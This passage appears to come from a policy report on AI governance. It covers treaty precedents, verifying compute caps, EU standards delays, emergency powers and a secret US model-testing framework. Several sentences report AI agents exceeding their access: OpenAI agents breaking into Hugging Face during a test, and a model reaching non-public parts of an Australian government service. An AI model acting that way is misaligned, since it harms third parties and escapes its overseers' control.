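The price of smuggled chips would be another useful indicator of whether the control works. If they sold in China for little more than the normal price, the control would be achieving little, because either smuggling had become easy or Chinese buyers no longer needed the chips much. A good new Chinese model would be weaker evidence that the control was failing, because DeepSeek has already produced one with restricted chips and its chief executive still complained that he could not get enough of them.

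## Whether treaties and technical standards can arrive in time

Export controls can slow Chinese developers without China's consent, but they leave American developers free to continue. Limiting both would take a treaty or something close to it. Treaties have a partly deserved reputation for arriving late, as do technical standards, which spell out how a company can meet a legal duty. Some treaties, though, have been very quick.

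### Six treaties and their dates

Negotiators first agree on a text, which governments sign. The treaty *enters into force*, or becomes binding, once enough governments have ratified it, usually with their legislatures' approval. The last column shows when an AI treaty would enter into force if talks began in January 2027 and went at the same pace.

| Treaty | Serious talks began | Signature | Entry into force | Total time | Same pace from January 2027 |
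|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 3 months | April 2027 |
| Convention on assistance after nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | February 1987 | 7 months | August 2027 |
| Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy ozone | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month | February 2029 |
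| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 6 months | July 2031 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4 years 11 months | December 2031 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month | February 2044 |

A treaty that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would be in time if transformative AI arrived in 2029, but one that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention would be too late even if it arrived in 2040.

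The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took three weeks to sign if we count from 15 July 1963, when the final talks opened in Moscow. But those talks were short because diplomats had already spent almost five years finding out what the other side would refuse.

### What made the fast ones fast

The two accident conventions followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Governments shared the same fear, and much of the technical work already existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on what countries should report after an accident and how they should help one another. Experts turned these into two treaty texts in about four weeks. The notification convention needed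 only three countries to accept it to enter into force, and a country that hid a serious accident could expect its neighbours to detect the radiation.

The conventions were also fast because they required so little. Neither limits how a country builds or runs its reactors. A treaty with duties on reactor safety entered into force only in October 1996, ten and a half years after the explosion.

Three governments negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They made it easy to verify by leaving underground tests out of the ban, because they could not agree how to check for them. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere from abroad, but the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union would accept three at most. Both countries went on to carry out hundreds more tests underground.

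A fast treaty can have more parties. More than twenty countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day. By then, scientists had been warning about ozone-depleting chemicals since 1974, a framework treaty had been ready since 1985, and a few companies made most of the world's supply. The protocol also lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new ratification. An AI treaty would need a similar way to adjust its compute threshold, which could become outdated within a couple of years.

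The Chemical Weapons Convention is the least encouraging precedent and probably the closest to AI. Many chemicals used in weapons are also used in plastics or medicines, so negotiators had to agree on inspections of ordinary factories. AI chips pose the same problem, because the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a customer service bot.

All six treaties in the table succeeded, so the table is too optimistic. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and nine have not, including the United States and China. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed ratification by only 50 countries, which could be any countries, and reached that number in a little over three years, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI treaty could avoid both outcomes by entering into force as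 soon as the United States and China had ratified it.

### AI agreements so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its members began negotiating in 2022 and opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, and it was still not in force at the end of 2025. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it exempts national security and most research, so it would do little to limit frontier training even if every country joined.

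The AI summits have produced texts more quickly, but none of them are binding. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. The New Delhi meeting a year later ended in another voluntary declaration. By then the organisers had changed the name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" and then to "AI Impact Summit". Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027.

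In September 2024, UN member governments promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The panel is to summarise research each year without recommending policies, and it is not allowed to study military AI. The dialogue's first two meetings were set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. These bodies might provide some of the shared knowledge that a treaty needs, but neither has a mandate to negotiate one.

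Talks between the United States and China matter more, and they sped up in 2026. The two governments had met once on AI under President Biden, in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing two years later, delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that officials held a first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations in September.

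Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to make the dialogue permanent and to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the commitment in three sentences in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit overall, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

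The channel resembles the 1986 notification convention but lacks much of its content. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who worries that without shared criteria one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

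The missing threshold may be the easier thing to fix. The 1986 convention has no numerical threshold either. It covers releases that could matter for safety in another country, but it does list what a government must report, such as the time, place and nature of the accident. It is also open to every country, which matters because an AI incident can affect countries outside a two-country arrangement. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during a training exercise. The US–China arrangement would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

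Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. That would be hard to verify, because an officer who approves a machine's plan without reading it leaves much the same record as one who studies it carefully.

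Neither government has promised to slow down. Bessent's account of the dialogue in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) covers model testing and serious incidents but no such commitment. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### What a limit on training would have to verify

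Under a treaty that capped the size of training runs, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are computing, whether a developer is getting around the cap by distilling another model or using better algorithms, and who holds copies of the dangerous models that already exist.

How hard the first question is depends on the cap. An H200 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so N chips reach a total of C operations in

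t = C / (3.5 × 10¹⁹ × N) days.

Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips would reach that level in 29 days, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run within a month, anyone evading the ban would need about 100,000 chips, which use as much electricity as a small city and are difficult to hide from satellites.

A cap at 10²⁶ would therefore be much easier to police than one at 10²⁴, just as atmospheric nuclear tests were easier to police than underground ones. To enforce the lower cap, inspectors would have to find a thousand chips among many millions. The median estimate is that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, enough for 140 hidden clusters of that size. This is why Scher and colleagues want all clusters of more than about 16 top chips in monitored buildings. But the higher cap would miss a growing number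 of dangerous models as training needed less compute, just as the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

For the second question, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a compact fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole run. Repeating the entire run would be far too expensive, so inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and check whether the fingerprints matched. The developer would still have to let inspectors check the chips and rerun parts of its secret training process, perhaps in a building that both sides controlled.

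Before agreeing to any limit, governments could register new chips as factories produce them, write definitions, train inspectors and practise inspecting their own companies' data centres. This preparation would not secure a rival's consent to inspections of its military sites. But each year of unrecorded sales makes existing chips harder to count, so even a government that doesn't expect to want a treaty until 2035 has a reason to start the register now.

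### How European standards fell behind

The EU planned to rely on *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, for much of its AI Act. Once the Commission has officially listed a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers.

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The standards were not ready by then. In October 2025 the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, adopted emergency measures, such as letting a delayed draft skip its final vote if countries had already approved it at the comment stage. They aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026, about 20 months late. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025.

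The work was slow partly because hundreds of experts from many countries, most of them volunteers, had to reach consensus. It was also unfamiliar, because standards bodies have long experience of judging whether a lift is safe but much less of judging whether hiring software respects fundamental rights. An international standard on managing AI came out in December 2023, but it dealt more with how a company organises itself than with whether its products harm people.

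A company can legally comply without a harmonised standard, but it has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means and then persuade a regulator. Businesses used this uncertainty to argue for delay, and legislators postponed most of the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months. The Commission had originally wanted something closer to a trigger clause, under which the duties would start some months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date in case that never happened. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. That was probably wise, because companies help write the standards and would have a reason to delay them if the law waited for them.

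### Codes and test methods as substitutes

Officials can get technical detail much faster if they don't insist on a full consensus.

| Instrument | Time to produce | Legal effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | 3 years 7 months, if ready in December 2026 | Presumption that a company complies | Consensus is slow |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 9 months | Helps a company show that it complies | Companies can refuse to sign |
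| US guide to generative AI risks | 9 months | None, voluntary | A new president can have it rewritten |
| British cyberattack tests | Days to run, but years to develop | None, needs companies' consent | Models can outgrow tests in about a year |

President Biden's 2023 order gave NIST 270 days to write the American guide, and NIST published it on the last day. A year later the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and other subjects from the framework the guide belongs to.

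On a short timeline, codes and tests are the better choice, since a standard that arrives in 2030 would be little help if it is needed in 2029. They also make the later standard easier to write, because a committee that starts from a code companies have used for three years has fewer arguments left to settle and can discard the parts that failed. On a long timeline, the danger is that nobody finishes the standard and companies keep following a document from 2025 because there is no other.

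### Whether fear would be enough

People who think treaties are out of reach on short timelines point first to politics. If AI arrives in 2029, most of the negotiating would fall within Trump's term. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Two-thirds of the Senate would also have to approve a formal American treaty. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that the United States and China each saw the other as the problem. Even willing governments would have to design inspections that nobody has tried on AI.

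Those who favor preparing anyway reply that such obstacles can shrink quickly after a scare. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty seven weeks after it was signed. Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratification, as they did for 47 years with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. MIRI's researchers have already published a complete draft agreement for a halt, and a few dozen specialists could keep several other drafts up to date for less than the cost of one large training run.

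The events of 2026 partly support each side. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is quick by diplomatic standards. But they had begun discussing guardrails in May, before the break-in, and the agreement imposes no binding duties. Fear of an accident may also have a different effect when the two countries are competing over the technology that caused it. Radiation from Chernobyl did not make reactors more attractive to build, but a government frightened by an AI that can break into foreign networks may also want one.

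The argument that drafts take little work to prepare is persuasive up to a point, but the Chernobyl precedent would be harder to repeat than it seems. The 1986 negotiators worked from guidelines published by an international agency that the Soviet Union belonged to. A text written by American researchers alone saves drafting time but resolves none of the disagreements with Beijing. Joint technical work would be more useful, and it can begin without any promise to slow AI development. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The two governments could, for example, agree on a list of reportable incidents and practise sending each other alerts.

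On a 2029 timeline, that kind of notification agreement is realistic, and a cap on the very largest training runs is possible if something frightens both governments soon. A full halt with inspections of small clusters would need the speed of the Montreal Protocol and the intrusiveness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a combination that none of the six treaties achieved. A 2040 timeline leaves enough time for such a halt, provided that the delay before talks begin is shorter than the talks themselves.

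## Speed and democratic legitimacy

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and a statute has to pass both chambers of Congress, but the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours. Fast measures are often fast because fewer people have a say in them. They move decisions from legislatures to presidents, agencies and companies, and often from public hearings to private meetings.

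The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* comes from consent and procedure, such as elections, public debate and fair rules. *Output legitimacy* comes from solving problems that people care about. A measure can be strong on one and weak on the other. An elected parliament approved the EU's AI Act, but for a year nobody could enforce its duties on general-purpose models with fines.

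By contrast, the American restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 lasted 18 days, during which Anthropic worked with officials to improve the models' security. But the Commerce Department imposed them without disclosing its concern and negotiated their removal in private. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators argued that this secrecy could also lead to worse results, because customers who cannot predict when officials will suspend an American model may switch to Chinese ones. The senators noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension.

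### Emergency powers that need growing majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a way to combine speed with consent in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an essay prompted by the attacks of 11 September 2001. The president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two, after which they would lapse unless a majority of the legislature approved them for about two more months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which parliament can extend an emergency once by a simple majority but needs 60% for every later extension.

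Under Ackerman's scheme, either party could end the emergency powers after about two and a half months if each held more than 40% of the seats in Congress, and a minority of just over 20% could end them after about six and a half months. He was thinking of terrorism, where the danger of a second attack may fade as the police investigate. A dangerous AI model does not become safer with time, so the powers could run out while the danger remained. Ackerman could answer that a lasting danger calls for an ordinary law, but the American drug law of 1938 and the accounting law of 2002 each took eight months, by which time extending the powers would need an 80% vote.

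A more common objection is that emergency powers outlast the emergency, regardless of the rules. The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in 2003 that governments come to treat exceptional measures as normal and build on them in the next crisis. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that this happens systematically, since Americans have regained many of the freedoms they lost in wartime.

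The record of declared emergencies in the United States mostly supports Gross. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. By late 2025, about 50 emergencies were in force. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than 40 years later.

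Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or groups, so they often last because both parties want to keep the policy. But an old declaration can serve new purposes. The Biden administration, for example, based its 2024 cloud computing proposal on an emergency declared almost nine years earlier.

The 1976 act failed to limit emergencies mainly because they continue unless somebody stops them. To end one against the president's wishes, Congress now needs enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Under Ackerman's rules, it would have lapsed without majority approval.

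The Patriot Act's sunset clauses had mixed results. Two powers kept their expiry dates, one to demand business records and one to wiretap a suspect who switches phones. Congress extended both repeatedly, including for four years in 2011, when few members seem to have understood that officials were using the business records power to collect phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden's leaks made this public in 2013. When the powers next expired, in June 2015, Congress restored them within days but banned the bulk collection. They lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the act passed, because the two chambers could not agree on another extension. An expiry date therefore seems to work better when legislators know how officials have used the power.

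### The secret testing framework

Legislators lack details of the White House's framework for testing frontier models. Trump's June order on voluntary pre-release review gave officials 60 days to write it. On 3 August, an official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August White House staff discussed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

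The framework should explain how developers can find out whether it covers a model, what security rules apply while the government has access, and which "trusted partners" may also use the model before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported a planned exemption for those models. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on companies sharing their models with it.

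Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text in August and sued for it on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

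Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld documents, which includes the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies specifying which partners may use a model before release. The government identified only one record on its legal authority, a draft of the June order, which it also withheld. In early November the framework was still unpublished, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal to release the records.

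### Why critics call it licensing

The June order explicitly ruled out a mandatory licensing system. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has created one anyway. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely on 9 July, the day after Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

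A company that has just seen a competitor lose its products will probably treat a government request as an order. This arrangement is weaker than ordinary licensing because a developer can still legally release a model without a review, but harsher because the developer may not know what standard officials will apply or how to appeal.

The five senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns in June. They wanted to know which laws it relied on, who made the decisions, how companies could respond to evidence against them, and how officials would distinguish an isolated way around a model's safeguards from an unacceptable danger. They also asked the administration to work with Congress to put a public framework into law. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October about industry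 influence on the framework.

Free-market groups criticized this as well as Democrats. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), as did Public Citizen. The signatories thought that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also wanted members of Congress to see the administration's framework before writing their own.

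Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. The June order classifies the tests of cyber skills and the threshold at which a model is covered. If developers knew them, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign spies could use a published list of trusted partners to choose whom to hack for access to an unreleased model. The government also said the names came from confidential customer lists. ARI's coalition accepted that some parts might have to stay secret.

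These reasons do not justify withholding everything. The order did not classify the framework, and in August a White House official told Axios only that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone". By October the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That may be true of some passages, but an attacker would gain little from knowing which agency makes the decision, how long it takes, what law it relies on and how a company can appeal.

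Semafor's *Reed's view* suggests a more innocent explanation, that AI testing is still at an early stage and so the government does not yet have much to hide. The framework's length fits that explanation. If so, secrecy would protect little while making abuse harder to detect. Conner imagines the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, getting early access to a model before an election. He has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders currently have no way to check.

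### The fight over state AI laws

State legislatures have passed public rules for frontier models while Congress has not, but the administration has tried to weaken those rules too. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, a form of *pre-emption*, in which federal law displaces state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The moratorium would have lasted until 2035, so if transformative AI had arrived before then, Americans would have had to rely almost entirely on Congress, which had not yet passed rules to replace those of the states.

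Trump then pursued a similar goal by executive order. Opposition from many members of Congress, including Republicans, delayed an early draft, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), but he signed a revised version on 11 December. In it, he directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also included funding conditions similar to ones that Congress had considered but not enacted (Orrick, *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete step to carry out the order.

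The order had modest effects over the next six months. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit challenging Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but states continued to pass AI laws, according to Pillsbury. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and New York amended its RAISE Act in March but kept it. The order may also have discouraged some legislators from proposing bills, but that effect would be hard to measure.

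The Senate rejected a long moratorium with no federal standard to replace the state laws, but some senators who opposed it might accept a shorter one with a standard, such as the three-year version in the Great American AI Act. Pre-emption can also be more democratic than leaving rules to the states, since California's rules affect models that people in Ohio use, and Ohioans cannot vote for California's legislators. This is a reason for Congress to set a national rule, but it does not justify a president seeking by executive order what the Senate has just rejected.

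### When waiting leaves the decision to companies

Defenders of fast executive action can reply that delay also lets decisions be made without the public's consent. While Congress debates, a few companies decide what to train, who gets access and when to release it. Voters can at least remove a president, but they can't remove the people who run these companies. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, and OpenAI ran the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

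This is a good answer to anyone who treats inaction as neutral. It is a weaker defence of the testing framework, because the leading companies helped shape it and the public cannot read it. Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) worry that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A president who abuses his power can also do more damage than a company can, since Anthropic can withhold its own model but cannot stop OpenAI from releasing one.

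If transformative AI arrives in 2029, Congress may not act in time, so the practical choice may be between letting the president set the rules and letting the companies set them. If it arrives in 2040, Congress has time to pass a statute, and the danger is that a system improvised in 2026 will become permanent before anyone votes on it.

### Safeguards that cost little time

Some safeguards apply only after the government's first response, so they would not slow it. The easiest is to publish more. Officials could release the framework now with the sensitive passages removed, and explain each restriction within a month or so. Since 2015, the US government has had to review important rulings of its secret surveillance court for release and publish at least a summary. Officials could give the names of trusted partners to congressional committees in confidence, then publish them once the model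 is on general sale and spies have less to gain.

Automatic expiry works only if renewal takes some effort. The FRONTIER Act would require a new finding of danger for renewal, which is stricter than the rule for national emergencies, but the executive would still decide alone. If renewal required a vote in Congress instead, officials could still suspend a model without anyone's approval for up to 135 days, the combined length of the bill's provisional and final orders.

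Conner proposes letting Congress override a restriction. Requiring Congress's approval is safer because a president can veto an override, as the border emergency shows. In 2019 a Senate committee backed a bill under which most new national emergencies would end after 30 days unless Congress approved them, but it never became law. The drawback of requiring approval is that Congress may be away or deadlocked when a restriction comes up for renewal. In September 2026 the House left for six weeks during the debate over AI safeguards. A law could require Congress to return and vote by a fixed date, but its members could still deadlock.

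Courts can sometimes act quickly. Anthropic won a temporary order against the Pentagon's measures 17 days after it sued. However, a company that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate, and its customers may have no right to sue. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor who wanted to stop a screening had to go to court promptly and prove the case for a ban. Congress could apply the same rule to AI models. Officials could suspend a model at once but would have to justify the suspension to a judge within a few weeks, even if the company didn't complain.

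## What happens when a policy meets the wrong timeline

A national strategy based on the wrong timeline for advanced AI takes much longer to undo than a mistaken order against one AI model, which a judge can reverse within weeks. By the time the strategy is undone, the government may have lost the time or public trust it needs for a better one, so it makes sense to test a policy against several possible futures before adopting it.

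One way to do this is *robust decision making*. As Mengesha (2026) explains in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, planners usually forecast the future and then choose the best response. This leads to deadlock if they can't agree on a forecast, and to a failed plan if the forecast is wrong. In robust decision making, planners instead test each policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. People who disagree about when AI will arrive may still agree on those conditions.

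A quicker test is to write one plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the group tried this on its own plan for a US–Chinese pause. The group realised that much of the technology needed to verify the pause did not exist yet, so it added a crash programme to develop it before the pause. But one story tests only one arrival date for advanced AI, and a detailed story can seem more likely than it is.

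### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) sort possible futures into eight worlds, using three questions with two answers each. Will AI accelerate towards superintelligence, or remain "bounded and jagged" (excellent at some tasks, poor at others and limited at least for a while)? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy for rivals to copy? Is China racing to the frontier?

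| World | AI progress | Copying | China racing? | Export controls | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Tighten to the limit of what officials can enforce | Consider a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | No | No specific advice, but protect weights, compute and talent | Probably unnecessary |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Useless if China has its own chips, otherwise a way to buy time | Race defensively, without a single national champion |
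| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | No | No specific advice | Holding back is more attractive, but risky |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Yes | Still valuable, if they don't hinder American sales elsewhere | Fund research, but not at emergency levels |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | No | No specific advice, but keep critical parts at home | Unnecessary, since the lead is comfortable |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Yes | Less useful and sometimes harmful | Match China's pace and spread American systems abroad |
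| 8 | Bounded | Easy | No | No specific advice | Weaker case for public spending |

The advice on export controls depends heavily on how easy it is to copy breakthroughs. Mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project makes sense only in World 1, so its supporters have to be right about all three questions. If each answer had a 60% chance of being right and the answers were independent, World 1 would have a probability of about 22%. But the answers are probably linked, because China is more likely to race if it thinks superintelligence is close.

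Sullivan and Feldman recommend that policymakers first choose a *base case*, the world they consider most likely, and check whether each policy makes sense there. Policymakers should then look for ways to limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones. Finally, they should hedge by favouring policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse, and by identifying those that would do harm if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that a different world was becoming more likely.

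It is hard to judge how reversible a policy is. A president can repeal an export rule in a day, but repeal does not close the Chinese chip factories the rule encouraged. Allowing sales is not fully reversible either, because the United States cannot recall chips already sold.

The framework's first question also combines how far AI will go with how soon. AI that improves steadily and reaches superintelligence in 2045 has neither accelerated nor plateaued. The date matters because strict chip controls could be valuable in a World 1 that arrives in 2029 but nearly useless in one that arrives in 2045, when China may make its own chips. Policymakers who use the table should therefore write a date beside each world and consider whether copying will still be hard by then.

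### Three strategies on three timelines

SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, deal with dates more directly. (This is Justin Bullock, not Charlie Bullock of LawAI.) They compare three strategies:

- *Cooperative development* uses regulation and international agreements to help responsible developers build defences before dangerous AI spreads.
- *Strategic advantage* is close to Aschenbrenner's mobilisation, with a government-led project that tries to win the race.
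- A *global moratorium* is close to MIRI's halt.

The best choice depends on the timeline and on the difficulty of *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with strict oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
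| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If AI is more than 20 years away, cooperation is best no matter how hard alignment is, because researchers have time to find new methods. If it is less than five years away, the best policy depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If AI arrives extremely soon, such as in 2027, a moratorium becomes more attractive even if alignment is easy, because society would have had little time to prepare for misuse.

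These are three people's judgements, not experimental results. They are based on the assumptions that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. A reader who thinks a national AI project would probably start a war should rate it lower in every cell.

The analysis is more persuasive about how hard it is to switch strategies. A government can move from cooperation to either of the other strategies fairly easily, but an arms race is hard to stop. Starting one too early could speed up AI development without securing a lead. A failed moratorium might also be worse than none if it slowed only the most careful developers. These are good reasons to start with cooperation when the timeline is unclear, but a government might recognise a short timeline too late to switch.

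### A break-even probability

A simple example shows how much the probability of early arrival matters. Suppose a government can choose a fast policy, such as emergency limits on training, or a slow one, such as a carefully written statute. The payoffs below are invented and measure each policy's net benefit in arbitrary units.

| Policy | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70 | −10 |
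| Slow | 10 | 30 |

If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the expected values are

fast: 70p − 10(1 − p) = 80p − 10

slow: 10p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 20p

They are equal when 100p = 40, so the fast policy is better if p is above 40%. In general, if the fast policy does better by G when AI arrives early and the slow one does better by C when AI arrives late, the break-even probability is C / (C + G). Here G is 60 and C is 40.

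A forecaster who moved from 35% to 45% would therefore have to recommend the opposite policy. Forecasts often move that much within a year, so a government that followed them closely might keep abandoning half-finished work.

It could combine the two policies instead. If it put half its effort into each and got half of each payoff, it would score 40 for early arrival and 10 for late. This mixture never has the highest expected value, because its expected value is the average of the other two. But the first part of an effort often does the most good. Ten inspectors, for example, may achieve more than half as much as twenty. If a well-designed mixture therefore scored 50 and 20, its expected value would be 20 + 30p, which is higher than that of either policy alone when p is between 20% and 60%.

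*Regret* is another way to compare policies. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate policy, defines it as the difference between the outcome people get and the best one they could have had. The study tested policies against 100 models and selected the one whose greatest regret was smallest. This table applies the same rule to the example.

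| Policy | Expected value at p = 40% | Regret if early | Regret if late | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 22 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Slow | 22 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Half of each | 22 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Well-designed mixture | 32 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Even the half-and-half policy has a lower maximum regret than either pure policy. The case for mixing is therefore stronger for a government that wants to avoid a very bad mistake than for one that wants the best average outcome.

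The regret rule has two weaknesses. It ignores probability, so it would select the mixture even for someone 99% sure that AI would arrive late. It also depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose an adviser adds a gamble that scores −100 if AI arrives early and 100 if it arrives late. The gamble's greatest regret is 170, so the rule would never select it. But adding it raises the mixture's greatest regret to 80 and the slow policy's to 70, so the rule now selects the slow policy. Officials should treat regret as a check on expected value and leave out options nobody would seriously consider.

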